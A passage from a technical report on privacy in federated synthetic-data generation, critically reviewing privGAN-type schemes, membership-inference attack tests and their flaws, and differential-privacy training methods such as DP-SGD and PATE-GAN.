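Most of the gain comes from sharing the central discriminator, which raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.67. Separate λs added another 0.02. The final AUC of 0.69 is clearly better than 0.59, but the classifier is still weak. The result is also less favourable to patients than one would expect from the AUC, because FELICIA's images made the classifier better on benign lesions but worse on both cancers, compared with training on the hospital's own real images. The better score on moles, the type the hospital lacked, did not come from the second hospital, since the local GAN did just as well on them, apparently by leading the classifier to call more lesions benign.

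Choosing the λs is also difficult. Rajotte and colleagues tested the generator every 50 passes over 100,000 passes, for many pairs of λs, and kept the settings that did best on a balanced set of real images. A hospital that needs this help would not have such a set. The researchers suggest using public data, or testing with DP on the second hospital's records. Testing on those records would mean using them up to 2,000 times for each pair of λs, and someone would have to account for the privacy loss.

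Using separate λs also weakens protection for the hospital with the most to protect. Rajotte and colleagues reason that the hospital with good data needs a smaller penalty for recognisable fakes. But that penalty discourages memorising, and they chose its strength for accuracy alone. A larger dataset makes memorising less likely, which may compensate. They ran the whole experiment on one central system and reported no attack test, so they did not measure the net effect on privacy.

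### Does privacy arise from the architecture?

According to both federated papers, privacy protection "naturally arises from the architecture". Real records and the networks exposed to them never leave their owner, and the one shared network is exposed only to fakes. *Federated Generative Privacy* (2019) had already made a similar argument. In its scheme, the owners share their generators, which never touch the data directly, and keep the networks that judge the fakes to themselves.

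The privGAN-type schemes prevent some attacks because no outside party receives a discriminator or an update computed directly from real records, as happens in FedGAN and MD-GAN. A server that follows the rules cannot run the usual reconstruction attacks on updates, because those updates are computed from synthetic records.

However, the fakes carry information about the real records, and the central discriminator learns from the fakes. Each step from record to fake to central discriminator can lose some of that information and cannot add any, but the design does not determine how much is lost. The utility results show that a good deal gets through. When a small bank's generator starts to draw recognisable digits because a second bank has joined, it has learned something about the second bank's images, and it could only have done so through the central discriminator. The architecture cannot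 ensure that the generator learns only the general shape of a digit and not a detail of one client's signature.

An owner could use the shared central discriminator to learn what another owner's generator produces. If an optimal discriminator gives a fake an 80% chance of coming from owner B and a 20% chance of coming from owner A, B's generator produces such records four times as often as A's. A could therefore make many fakes with its own generator and keep each with a probability proportional to this ratio. The fakes it keeps would approximate the output of B's generator, at least among the kinds of records that A's generator can make. A could also train a new generator until the central discriminator attributes its output to B, much as the attacker in Hitaj and colleagues' experiment used a shared classifier. None of the privGAN-type papers tests either attack.

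Even if the owners plan to exchange their finished fakes, letting A copy B's generator can expose more. A can make a copy in every round, including rounds in which B's generator was memorising, and B cannot check those fakes before they are exposed. The ratios also reveal company-level facts, because the central discriminator is trained to learn how the owners differ. If the fakes are entries in a misuse log, a ratio of four for requests about malware shows that B's generator, and probably B's log, has relatively more of them.

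Mukherjee and colleagues "strongly" recommend that anyone who releases a privGAN model leave out the central discriminator, because an attacker could use its ability to recognise a fake's source to infer membership. The federated version shares only this component. Its central discriminator is not trained on real records, which makes it less dangerous than the one they had in mind, but it can still recognise a fake's source, which was the reason for their warning. Rajotte and Ng ran an attack test on the local discriminators, which never leave their owners, but not on the central one.

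Experiments on other systems show that a model can leak records it was not trained on. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns only from a "teacher" model's answers. The teacher trained on the private records, and the student trained on different records that the teacher had labelled. Many had assumed that this separation would protect the private records. Membership attacks had a lower average success rate on the student than on the teacher, but for many private records they worked nearly as well.

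A test with a private photograph of a red parrot shows how a teacher model's answers can reveal what was in its training data. From the teacher's answers on ten other pictures, an attacker could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had been trained on the parrot photograph. Only two of the ten pictures showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and training on the parrot made the teacher slightly more likely to label them as birds. The attack was more successful when the attacker could also plant records in the teacher's training data, as any account holder can in a misuse log.

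A distilled student differs from a central discriminator. The attackers also trained about a hundred comparison models on data similar to the victim's. Few parties are likely to have such data, but a competitor in the same business is one of them.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, show that privacy can depend heavily on details that an architecture diagram leaves out, such as how synthetic images are initialised. One method they attacked condenses a private image collection into a small synthetic one and trains a classifier only on the synthetic images. They tested whether the attack could identify members of the private collection among deliberately mislabelled images, which models memorise most readily. The attack was allowed to wrongly flag only one non-member in 1,000. It identified 18% of the members when the synthetic images started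 as copies of real ones. Starting from random noise reduced this to 0.24%, little better than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 84% to 73%.

So an approver can accept the architecture as a reason to expect fewer kinds of attack. It gives no figure for what remains.

### Why these schemes avoided differential privacy

DP would provide the missing numerical bound on privacy loss. If every local discriminator trained with DP, the guarantee would also cover the generators, the synthetic data and the central discriminator, because they would all be computed from DP outputs and post-processing preserves DP. Rajotte and colleagues list a GAN with DP among the models that FELICIA could use, but they did not try it.

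Their reason was data quality, which was a fair reason in 2020. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared privGAN with a DP GAN, 25 was one of the lower values of epsilon that still gave usable images. At that value, differential privacy allows an outcome to be about 72 billion times as likely with a record as without it, which is practically no guarantee. They could not get reasonable images from a second kind of DP GAN. They concede that comparing classifier accuracy this way is not quite fair, because DP protects against far more than the membership attacks privGAN was built to resist.

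Rajotte and colleagues make an exception for very large datasets, where DP works well, but the small data owners these schemes are meant to help do not have such datasets. Better generators have not removed this difficulty. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), a modern image generator that did well with DP on pooled data failed on several datasets when the data were split among owners who each trained alone.

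### What has replaced GANs

Most early work on federated synthetic data used GANs. *Federated learning for generating synthetic data* (Little, Elliot and Allmendinger, October 2023) found 21 studies whose main aim was to produce such data, and most used GANs. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, May 2024) compared nearly 100 papers. Most still used GANs, but newer schemes based on diffusion models outperformed them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from records a little at a time, and it generates a new record by starting from pure noise.

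GANs are no longer the usual choice for new work. *Generative Models for Synthetic Data* (2025) calls them the "classics" of the field and ranks them behind diffusion models and large language models in popularity. In *Communication-efficient Federated Graph Classification via Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2026), replacing the diffusion models with either of two leading GANs made the results worse.

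The new schemes still have to send something, and *Regime-Aware Router Learning for Multi-Domain Medical Image Generation with Diffusion Experts* (2026) reports that some share model updates, some pool synthetic records from each site, and some combine the predictions of separately trained models. Pooling synthetic records is the simple exchange that failed for small owners of GANs, but it has become more attractive as generators have improved. Other schemes put a diffusion model already trained on other images on the server, so owners don't have to train one and send only descriptions of their images to steer it. *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises methods that send a description of each image as a privacy risk, and proposes sending combined descriptions of many images instead. That should reveal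 less about any one image, but a combined description of a rare category may rest on only a few records.

The evidence for privacy has not always improved as fast as the generators. *FederatedFactory* (2026) has each data owner train diffusion models on its own images. It compares a sample of the synthetic images with the most similar real ones and treats the visible differences as confirmation that the models did not memorise. Zhao and Zhang warn against this kind of reasoning, because synthetic images can reveal whether a particular image was in the training data even when they look nothing like the originals.

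Misuse logs and many evaluation records consist largely of text, which is now usually generated with a large language model, so an approver is unlikely to be offered privGAN for such records. But anyone can still make the argument from architecture about a language model that only sends out synthetic conversations.

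## Running a white-box attack test and judging the result

The architecture of privGAN-type schemes doesn't show how much information leaks, so their designers attack their own models to estimate it. The result is usually a single number, such as an attack accuracy of 0.12 where guessing would give 0.10. An approver needs to know how the testers obtained that number and how much could leak without changing it.

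### Scoring, sorting and counting

In 2019 Hayes and colleagues published an attack called LOGAN, which exploits a discriminator's tendency to score its own training records higher than other real ones. Both Mukherjee and colleagues and Rajotte and Ng used it. The tester plays an attacker who has the discriminator and a pool of candidate records that includes all the training records. The attacker also knows what fraction f of the pool the training records make up. The test has four steps:

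1. Run every candidate through the discriminator and note its score.
2. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Name the top fraction f as members of the training data.
4. Count how many of the named records really are members, and divide by the number named.

Suppose the pool holds 10,000 signatures and a bank trained its GAN on 1,000 of them, so f is 0.1. An attacker who picks 1,000 signatures at random gets about 100 right, an accuracy of 0.1. Mukherjee and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.467 against an ordinary GAN trained on handwritten digits. The same accuracy against the bank's GAN would mean 467 correct picks out of 1,000.

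PrivGAN has a separate discriminator for each part of the data, so the attacker has to combine several scores for each candidate record. The "max" version of the attack uses the highest score, because the discriminator that trained on a record should score it highest. Using the mean gave similar results. Both versions discard useful information about how the scores differ. If one discriminator scores a record far above the others, the record was probably in that discriminator's training data, whereas a record that every discriminator scores highly may just be typical. Neither paper reports an attack that compares the scores like this.

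### The oracle test and the Monte Carlo test

LOGAN finds members only if their scores are high. Mukherjee and colleagues added a test with an imaginary attacker, the oracle, who knows exactly how the scores of members and non-members are distributed. The tester divides the range of scores into bins and works out what share of the members (pᵢ) and of the non-members (qᵢ) falls into each bin i. The result is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

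TVD = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they do not overlap. When half the pool are members, the oracle's best strategy is to answer "member" for every bin that holds a larger share of the members than of the non-members. It is then right with probability (1 + TVD)/2. For example, if 70% of members and 40% of non-members fall into the upper of two bins, the distance is 0.3 and the oracle is right 65% of the time. No real attacker knows the distributions this well, so the test is meant as an upper limit for attacks that use a discriminator's scores.

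The recipient of a synthetic file has no discriminator to attack, so for this case Mukherjee and colleagues used a Monte Carlo test, published by Hilprecht and colleagues in 2019, that needs only synthetic records. The attacker has two sets of real records, one all from the training data and one all from outside it, and must tell which is which. The tester generates 100,000 synthetic images and reduces every image, real or synthetic, to the 40 numbers that capture most of the variation. The attacker then counts how many synthetic images lie close to the records in each set and picks the set with more neighbours as the training data. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

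This attack was only marginally better than guessing when applied to single records, but an attacker often has a set of records. For example, someone who holds a month of one customer's conversations with an AI developer's model can test whether that customer is in the misuse log. Testing the conversations together may reveal this even if testing any one of them would not.

### What the tests found for privGAN

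Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model on 10% of a dataset and averaged the results over ten runs. The four datasets contain images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (fashion-MNIST), faces (LFW) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). A larger λ puts more weight on making the generators' fakes indistinguishable from one another. The last column is for a GAN trained with DP at an epsilon of 25, which gives practically no privacy guarantee.

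| Test | Images | Guessing | Ordinary GAN | privGAN, λ = 0.1 | privGAN, λ = 1 | privGAN, λ = 10 | DP GAN, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGAN (accuracy) | Digits | 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| | Clothing | 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| | Faces | 0.1 | 0.724 | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| | Objects | 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.568 | 0.424 | 0.154 | 0.098 |
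| Oracle (TVD) | Digits | 0 | 0.438 | 0.310 | 0.235 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| | Clothing | 0 | 0.674 | 0.323 | 0.278 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| | Faces | 0 | 0.756 | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.261 | 0.045 |
| | Objects | 0 | 0.910 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.244 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo (accuracy) | Digits | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| | Clothing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| | Faces | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
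| | Objects | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

privGAN protects digits and faces well at λ = 1 if LOGAN is the only test used. It does much worse on photographs of objects, where the attack still reaches 0.424 and only λ = 10 brings it down to 0.154. A λ that high lowers image quality and causes some kinds of image to be over-represented.

The Monte Carlo results are less favorable. At λ = 1, which barely reduced usefulness on digits and clothing, the attacker still picked the right set of clothing images 70% of the time, compared with 75% for an ordinary GAN. Each figure is based on about 100 attacks, so it could be off by roughly five percentage points. Still, someone deciding whether to release a file of synthetic records should give these rows more weight than the LOGAN rows, since the recipient will have the file but not the discriminators.

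The tests can differ on which setting is safer. On faces, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers LOGAN's accuracy from 0.107 to 0.086 but raises the oracle's distance from 0.097 to 0.261. With a pool that is half members, the oracle's accuracy would rise from 55% to 63%. LOGAN's 0.086 is worse than guessing, which suggests that many members now score lower than non-members. LOGAN selects only the highest-scoring candidates, so it cannot exploit this, but an attacker who also considered lower scores might. Binning noise is unlikely to explain the rise in the oracle's distance, because the same test gave only 0.045 for the DP GAN on the same faces. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that raising λ too far may reduce the quality or diversity of the images and so weaken privacy.

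The oracle's figures for privGAN are probably too low as well. According to the pseudocode, the tester compares each discriminator's scores for all the training records with its scores for outside records. But with two generators, each discriminator has trained on only half of the training records. If it scores the other half like outside records, the measured distance is half what it would be if the tester used only the records that discriminator trained on, and with eight generators it is an eighth.

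This matters for the paper's claim that privacy improves as the number of generators grows. On clothing at λ = 1, the distance falls from 0.278 with two generators to 0.101 with eight. Multiplying by two and by eight to undo the dilution gives about 0.56 and 0.81, so the discriminators may have become better at recognising their own records. The correction is rough because it also multiplies the noise, but the published figures do not establish that privacy improves. In a federated scheme, where the secret is which bank a client uses, privacy depends on how well a discriminator recognises its own bank's records.

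The DP column shows that LOGAN can barely distinguish between models once its performance is close to guessing. Its scores for privGAN at λ = 10 and the DP GAN are similar on digits, clothing and faces. The oracle's distance is lower for the DP GAN on all four datasets, from half as large on digits to about a thirtieth as large on objects. However, the DP GAN's images were less useful.

For owners or regulators who want a certificate, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend the MACE framework, which some of them helped to develop. It extends the oracle test to other information an attacker might get from a model, and estimates the privacy loss with a confidence interval. The estimate applies to one dataset and one kind of query, so someone still has to think of the query a real attacker would use.

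### The test of the federated version

Rajotte and Ng repeated the LOGAN test with two data owners who trained together. For each digit, they mixed 200 training images with about 1,000 that no model had seen and scored them all with the local discriminators. The attack performed close to random guessing at every dataset size they tried. It usually did better against ordinary GANs, except on the digit 1, perhaps because handwritten 1s look so alike.

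It is hard to judge how close the attack's result is to guessing. Rajotte and Ng put the score expected from guessing at 0.2, but with 200 members in a pool of 1,200 it would be about 0.17. The attack picks only 200 suspected members per run, so the standard error from chance alone is about 0.024. A result of 0.2 could therefore be chance or a small leak.

Both owners again drew their digits from the same collection, whereas signatures would differ between real banks. If one bank's forms print a line under the signature, its discriminator may learn to treat the line as a feature of real signatures, and an attacker could then link any signature with a line to that bank. A test that uses two random halves of one collection cannot detect this kind of leak.

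The bigger problem is that they attacked only the local discriminators. An attacker would have to break into both banks to get these. Each bank, however, already sees the central discriminator throughout training and may later receive the other's synthetic signatures. Even if the local discriminators are the easiest parts to attack, a failed LOGAN attack on one does not show that the generator trained with it is safe. For clothing images at λ = 10, LOGAN did no better than guessing on privGAN's discriminators, but the Monte Carlo attack on the generated images succeeded 64% of the time.

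*An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* describes an attack for someone who has the generator. The attacker trains a second network, an encoder, to find the input that would make the generator produce a given image, then passes a candidate record through the encoder and the generator. If the record comes back almost unchanged, it was probably in the training data. On average, this attack was about 19% more accurate than an earlier one with the same access, though LOGAN was still stronger for attackers who had the discriminator. The attacks worked best against GANs trained on few records. On images of digits, the auto-encoder attack was no better than guessing once the training set exceeded roughly 15,000 images.

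Rajotte and Ng saw the opposite pattern: ordinary GANs looked safer when they had less data. This is probably because the number of passes through the data was fixed, so a smaller dataset also meant less training. With a fifth of the images, an ordinary GAN received roughly 1,200 updates instead of about 6,000, which gave it less opportunity to memorise. If an attack barely works on an unprotected model trained on a given amount of data, its failure on a protected one is not evidence of protection. Their test is therefore least informative about owners of small datasets, whom the scheme is supposed to help.

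### How a leaking system passes

An accuracy figure for a whole pool is an average, so it can hide a record that is completely exposed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one chosen record is in the training data and 0 if it is not, which completely exposes that record while revealing nothing about the others.

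Suppose a tester runs this defence through a LOGAN-type test with 10,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members, including the exposed person. The attacker names that person with certainty and picks the other 999 names at random. On average, 100.8 of the names are right, compared with 100 if all were picked at random, so the accuracy is 0.1008. If the pool and the training data are twice as large, it falls to 0.1004. Adding well-protected people therefore makes the defence score better without helping the exposed person.

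The same arithmetic applies to privGAN's result of 0.12 on digits. That result could come from either of two situations that are very different for a bank's clients. The attacker might identify 25 of every 1,000 members with certainty and have to guess the rest, or every member might be very slightly exposed.

Real models expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and measured how many members an attacker could detect while wrongly flagging only one non-member in 1,000. The detection rate was 4% across all the photographs but 99.9% for the most exposed one. The most exposed photographs had wrong labels (people labelled "truck"), were ambiguous (a bird on a car) or showed something unusual (a boat on land). In a misuse log, the unusual records are likely to include the rare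 and serious cases that other developers most want to learn from.

### A stricter protocol

Few testers can train 20,000 models to find the worst-off record. Aerni and colleagues instead plant 500 canaries, records designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one, and train 64 models that each contain a random half of them. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that were absent, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 still corresponds to 16 false alarms. The tester reports the detection rate for the canaries alone. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mislabelled photographs came very close to the result for the most exposed photograph. Simply testing the 500 most exposed real photographs gave only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. (A privacy audit turns detection rates of this kind into a lower bound on epsilon.)

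Aerni and colleagues also use a stronger attack, which builds on LiRA. LOGAN applies one cut-off to every record, so a typical record outside the training data can score higher than an unusual one in it. LiRA judges each record separately. The attacker trains some models with the record and some without it, fits a bell curve to the record's scores in each group, and checks which curve makes the attacked model's score more likely.

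Aerni and colleagues applied this protocol to five defences for image classifiers whose designers or users had relied on failed attacks or intuition as evidence of privacy. HAMP scrambles the model's reported confidence scores. RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. SELENA trains many models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on the answers each gives for records it had not seen. Data-free distillation trains the final model entirely on synthetic images. Self-supervised learning, tested in two versions, learns mostly from images without their labels. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. DP-SGD, the usual way to train with DP, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise.

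| Defence | Standard attack, average record | Adapted attack, canaries | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
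| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |

Of the five methods, data-free distillation is the closest to a synthetic-data exchange, because its final model is never trained on real images. An attacker can detect almost three-quarters of the canaries, the second-worst result, although the method looks like the best on the usual test.

Much of the difference comes from adapting the attack and the canaries to the defence. HAMP's scrambled scores defeat an attack that relies on scores, so Aerni and colleagues used only the predicted labels, checking whether the model still classified a photograph correctly after small shifts and flips. This nearly tripled the detection rate for average records. Self-supervised learning largely ignores labels, so mislabelled canaries were useless there, but unusual images from another collection worked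 instead.

SELENA's weakness is the most relevant to privGAN, which also relies on splitting the data. SELENA's privacy proof shows that querying models about a record they were not trained on reveals nothing about that record, but it does not account for similar records. A model that was not trained on a photograph may still have learned the wrong label from a near-duplicate. The detection rate for mislabelled canaries was 13.8% without duplicates, 52.7% when each had a duplicate that was in the training data half the time, and 99.7% when the duplicate was always there. Misuse logs are full of near-duplicates, because people reword failed requests and copy jailbreaks from one another. A test with randomly chosen records would be a poor measure of the risk to these near-duplicates.

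Comparisons with DP can also mislead. None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a DP classifier with more than 80% accuracy, so DP seemed to produce only poor models. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored the guarantee. Their epsilon was above 3,000, which makes the guarantee meaningless, yet the attacks detected only 2.7% of the canaries. HAMP, the best of the five defences, leaked ten times as much at about the same accuracy.

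Noise does not always help this much. When DP-SGD was tuned to reach 91.8% accuracy, the detection rate rose to 63.2%, while SELENA had a lower detection rate and higher accuracy. All these results are for classifiers on one set of small photographs, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same for a text generator. But the faults in the tests carry over. The published tests of privGAN and its federated version report averages, use one cut-off for all records and plant no canaries.

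### Stronger attacks on a finished file

Attacks that need only the synthetic file have improved since LOGAN and the Monte Carlo test. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, present one called Gen-LRA for data in tables. The attacker needs the file and a reference sample of real records from the same population. To test a candidate record x, the attacker

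1. estimates from the reference sample R how common each kind of record is,
2. adds x to the sample and makes the estimate again,
3. takes the ten synthetic records most similar to x and checks whether adding x has made them more likely.

The score is the sum, over those ten synthetic records s, of

log p(s | R and x) − log p(s | R)

where p is the estimated density, roughly how common such records are. The score is high when synthetic records cluster around x in a region where the reference sample has few people. Suppose a bank's synthetic file has several customers in their nineties with three business loans each, and hardly anyone in the reference sample is like that. A real customer who fits the description was probably in the training data.

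Ward and colleagues compared nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, made from 35 real ones with nine types of generator. They measured each attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 39% of the synthetic datasets, and no other attack was best on more than 16%. Across the 100 runs with the most detected leakage, Gen-LRA's average AUC was 0.59 and the Monte Carlo attack's was 0.55. A version of LOGAN that uses only synthetic data averaged 0.49, no better than guessing, so a tester who had used only that attack would have reported that these datasets were safe.

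An attack with an AUC of 0.59 is still weak against the average record, and Ward and colleagues did not test the most exposed records separately. Gen-LRA was not the best attack on about 60% of the datasets, so a careful tester needs to run several attacks. The generators with the most realistic output also tended to leak the most. A generator with DP at an epsilon of 1 leaked the least and produced the worst data.

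Many organisations skip attacks and instead check how similar the synthetic records are to the real ones. A common measure is the distance to the closest record. The tester finds the most similar synthetic record for each real one, then averages the distances. Another measure is the share of synthetic records that exactly match a real one. Ward and colleagues object that these checks assume no particular attacker and make no comparison with people outside the training data. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a distance is suspicious. A 40-year-old customer with an average income will have a close match in any realistic file, whether or not the bank used their record. But for the customer with three business loans, even a fairly distant match could reveal that the bank used theirs.

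Distance-based attacks also work badly unless the generator has made near-copies. In one simulation, Ward and colleagues built every synthetic record by adding a moderate amount of noise to a training record. The Gen-LRA attack could identify about 40% of the members with no false alarms, roughly twice as many as an attack based on the nearest synthetic record. A synthetic dataset can therefore pass a similarity check because its copies are noisy, yet still reveal who was in the training data.

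### The case for attack tests

Despite these faults, attack tests give evidence about how much a particular dataset leaks. A DP guarantee instead covers every possible dataset, including ones built to make the procedure leak as much as it can. Yuan, Yang and colleagues argue in *VFLGAN* (2024) that real datasets rarely contain such a worst case, and that data owners and regulators mainly want to know how much their own data leaks. The DP-SGD results support them by showing a large gap between the worst-case bound and the leakage that attacks find. An epsilon above 100 million rules out nothing, but the best available attack found fewer than one canary in ten.

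Yuan and colleagues also show how to test what a federated scheme shares. In their scheme, two companies hold different information about the same people and train a GAN together with the help of a server. The tester picks one person's record and trains many generators with it and many without it. A classifier then learns to tell from the synthetic files whether the record was used. Its success rate on new files measures the leak for that person. The tester does the same with the intermediate results that the companies send to the server during training. A tester could run the same test on Rajotte and Ng's scheme, using the central discriminator's updates instead of those intermediate results. Each person tested needs a new batch of generators, which takes so much computation that a tester can run the test only for the few people most likely to be exposed.

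Ward and colleagues add that leakage depends on the attacker. If a company releases only a synthetic file and keeps the generator secret, they think the test should assume an attacker who has the file and some public data. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger, but a competitor may know which generator the company uses and may hold records from the same customers.

Aerni and colleagues point out that people routinely rely on unproven security. Banks use the AES cipher because nobody has broken it, even though no proof reduces its security to a well-studied mathematical problem. But cryptographers have tried to break AES for decades, while the designers of a new federated generator have usually tested it only against attacks they chose themselves. Aerni and colleagues accept that the worst-case dataset may be too pessimistic, but that does not justify testing the average record instead.

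Attack tests can also check whether synthetic data reveals company-level facts, which the usual DP guarantees don't protect. For example, a tester can try to estimate a developer's failure rate from its synthetic log and compare the estimate with the true rate.

### A checklist for a credible test

An approver who receives an attack test as evidence can check it against the following points.

- The testers attacked everything that each likely attacker can see. For a federated privGAN, that includes the central discriminator in every round and the synthetic records.
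- They tested the model that the owner will release, or one trained on the same data, with the same settings and for as long. Mukherjee and colleagues measured privacy and usefulness on models trained on different amounts of data and for different lengths of time.
- They used several attacks, including one that judges each record separately and one designed by someone who knows how the defence works.
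- They planted canaries that resemble the most exposed records. For a misuse log, these should include rare cases, reworded copies of the same request and whole accounts.
- They reported the detection rate for the canaries at no more than one false alarm in 1,000, with the number of guesses and the margin of error.
- The same attacks succeeded against an unprotected model trained on the same data.
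- They ran the same attacks on a DP generator tuned to be about as useful.
- They listed every attack they tried, including the ones that worked, and the owner will repeat the test with newer attacks before each further release.

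## Giving the shared data a differential-privacy guarantee

An attack test covers only the attacks it includes. To limit every possible attack, the data owner has to build the limit into the procedure that makes the synthetic data. For neural networks, the usual tool is DP-SGD.

### Adding noise to the discriminator

In a GAN, only the discriminator handles real records, so only its training needs the noise. Ordinary training works in small steps. The software takes a batch of records, computes for each one the change in the network's parameters that would improve its score (the record's gradient), and applies the average change. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and leave a recognisable trace. DP-SGD, as Ponomareva and colleagues set it out, replaces each step with this one:

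1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each record separately.
3. Clip it: if gᵢ is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to the total for every parameter.
5. Divide by the batch size B and update the discriminator.

The update is therefore based on

(1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²)]

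where N stands for noise from a normal distribution. Clipping means that one record can move the sum by at most C, however strange the record is, and the noise is large enough relative to C to mask a change of that size. Software called a privacy accountant then works out the total epsilon and delta over all the steps. More steps raise the total. Random batches lower it, because a record that was probably not in the batch probably had no effect on the step.

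The generator is trained only on the discriminator's feedback on synthetic records, so by post-processing it has the same privacy guarantee as the discriminator, and so do the synthetic records it produces. Anything else that uses the real records needs its own share of the privacy budget. An owner who tries 20 clipping limits and keeps the generator whose output looks most like the real data has used the real data in 20 training runs and again in each comparison.

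The noise needed depends on epsilon and on the method used to account for privacy loss. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) calculates the noise for a text generator that trains for 512 steps and uses each record about eight times, with a delta of one in a million. With an older accounting method, an epsilon of 1 requires a noise level (σ) of 2.34. With a more exact method, 2.18 is enough for the same guarantee. An epsilon of 8 requires 0.71, so moving from 8 to 1 roughly triples the noise.

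GANs train poorly with this noise. DP-SGD adds it to the gradient of every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a small discriminator with 110,000 parameters, batches of 128 records, and σ and C both equal to one, the noise has a length of about 330, while the 128 clipped gradients add up to at most 128 even if they all point the same way. Over many steps the noise partly cancels out and the signal accumulates, which is why DP-SGD can work. But a GAN's generator reacts to the noisy discriminator throughout training, and the two can easily fall out of balance. *Federated Generative Privacy* reported in 2019 that it was "extremely difficult" to train GANs with enough noise for a meaningful guarantee. Bigger batches help because they strengthen the signal without adding noise to the sum, but an owner with 300 forged signatures has too few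 records for them.

### PATE-GAN and its voting teachers

PATE-GAN, which Jordon and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds the noise to votes instead of gradients. The owner splits the real records into parts that do not overlap and trains a separate discriminator, called a teacher, on each part. In every round:

1. The generator makes new fakes, and each teacher votes on whether each fake is real.
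2. The owner adds random noise to the two vote counts and takes the larger as the label.
3. Another discriminator, the student, trains on the fakes with these noisy labels and never sees a real record.
4. The generator trains to fool the student, and the teachers train on the new fakes.

Each real record is in only one teacher's share of the data, so it can change at most one vote on any synthetic record. Noise that is large enough to hide one vote therefore hides the real record's effect on the vote count. The privacy guarantee also covers the student and the generator, while the teachers are kept secret.

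The method needs many teachers. Suppose the owner uses Laplace noise with an epsilon of 0.1 for each vote. The noise then reverses a unanimous decision about 44% of the time with five teachers and about 1% of the time with 100. But a bank with 300 forgeries could give each of 100 teachers only three. Training the student is also difficult because it sees only fakes and can't learn what passes for real until the teachers classify some as real.

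Mukherjee and colleagues tried PATE-GAN with five teachers, the default in the code they used, and got no recognisable images. They could not find anyone who had used it to generate images successfully. Their result does not rule out using PATE-GAN for tables, but a new project has better options for those, and researchers have found bugs in public PATE-GAN code.

### Who adds the noise in a federated GAN

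When several owners train a generator together, where they add the noise determines whom each owner must trust. The safest arrangement is for each owner to train a DP generator alone and share only its output. Each owner's guarantee then depends on nobody else, but small owners still have too little data and must also add noise.

Saleem and Fan, in *Private Data Synthesis from Decentralized Non-IID Data*, compared this arrangement with their own scheme, DP-FedProx GAN. In each round, a server sends the shared discriminator to a few randomly chosen owners. Each owner trains it briefly on its own records, clips the whole update and returns it. The server averages the updates, adds noise, and uses the noisy discriminator to train the generator.

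Because the whole update is clipped, the guarantee covers the owner's entire contribution. But Saleem and Fan's default epsilon is 64.11, which allows one owner's participation to make an outcome up to about 7 × 10²⁷ times as likely. Their standard experiment has only ten owners, so an epsilon small enough to give meaningful protection would require far more noise.

The owners also have to trust the server, because it receives their updates before adding the noise. Saleem and Fan describe the server as potentially untrusted, but the guarantee covers only what the server passes on. Secure aggregation shows a server only the sum of several updates, but it would not help with the default settings, which select one owner in ten per round. With ten owners, the sum would be a single owner's update.

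The scheme does produce better images than GANs that each owner trains alone. Saleem and Fan used the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and they cover many classes. Real digits scored 9.9. With 40 owners, DP-FedProx GAN scored about 7, while locally trained DP GANs and privGANs scored about 4. But the local DP GANs had a modest guarantee for each record, with a default epsilon of 4.01, while DP-FedProx GAN's guarantee for each owner was practically empty.

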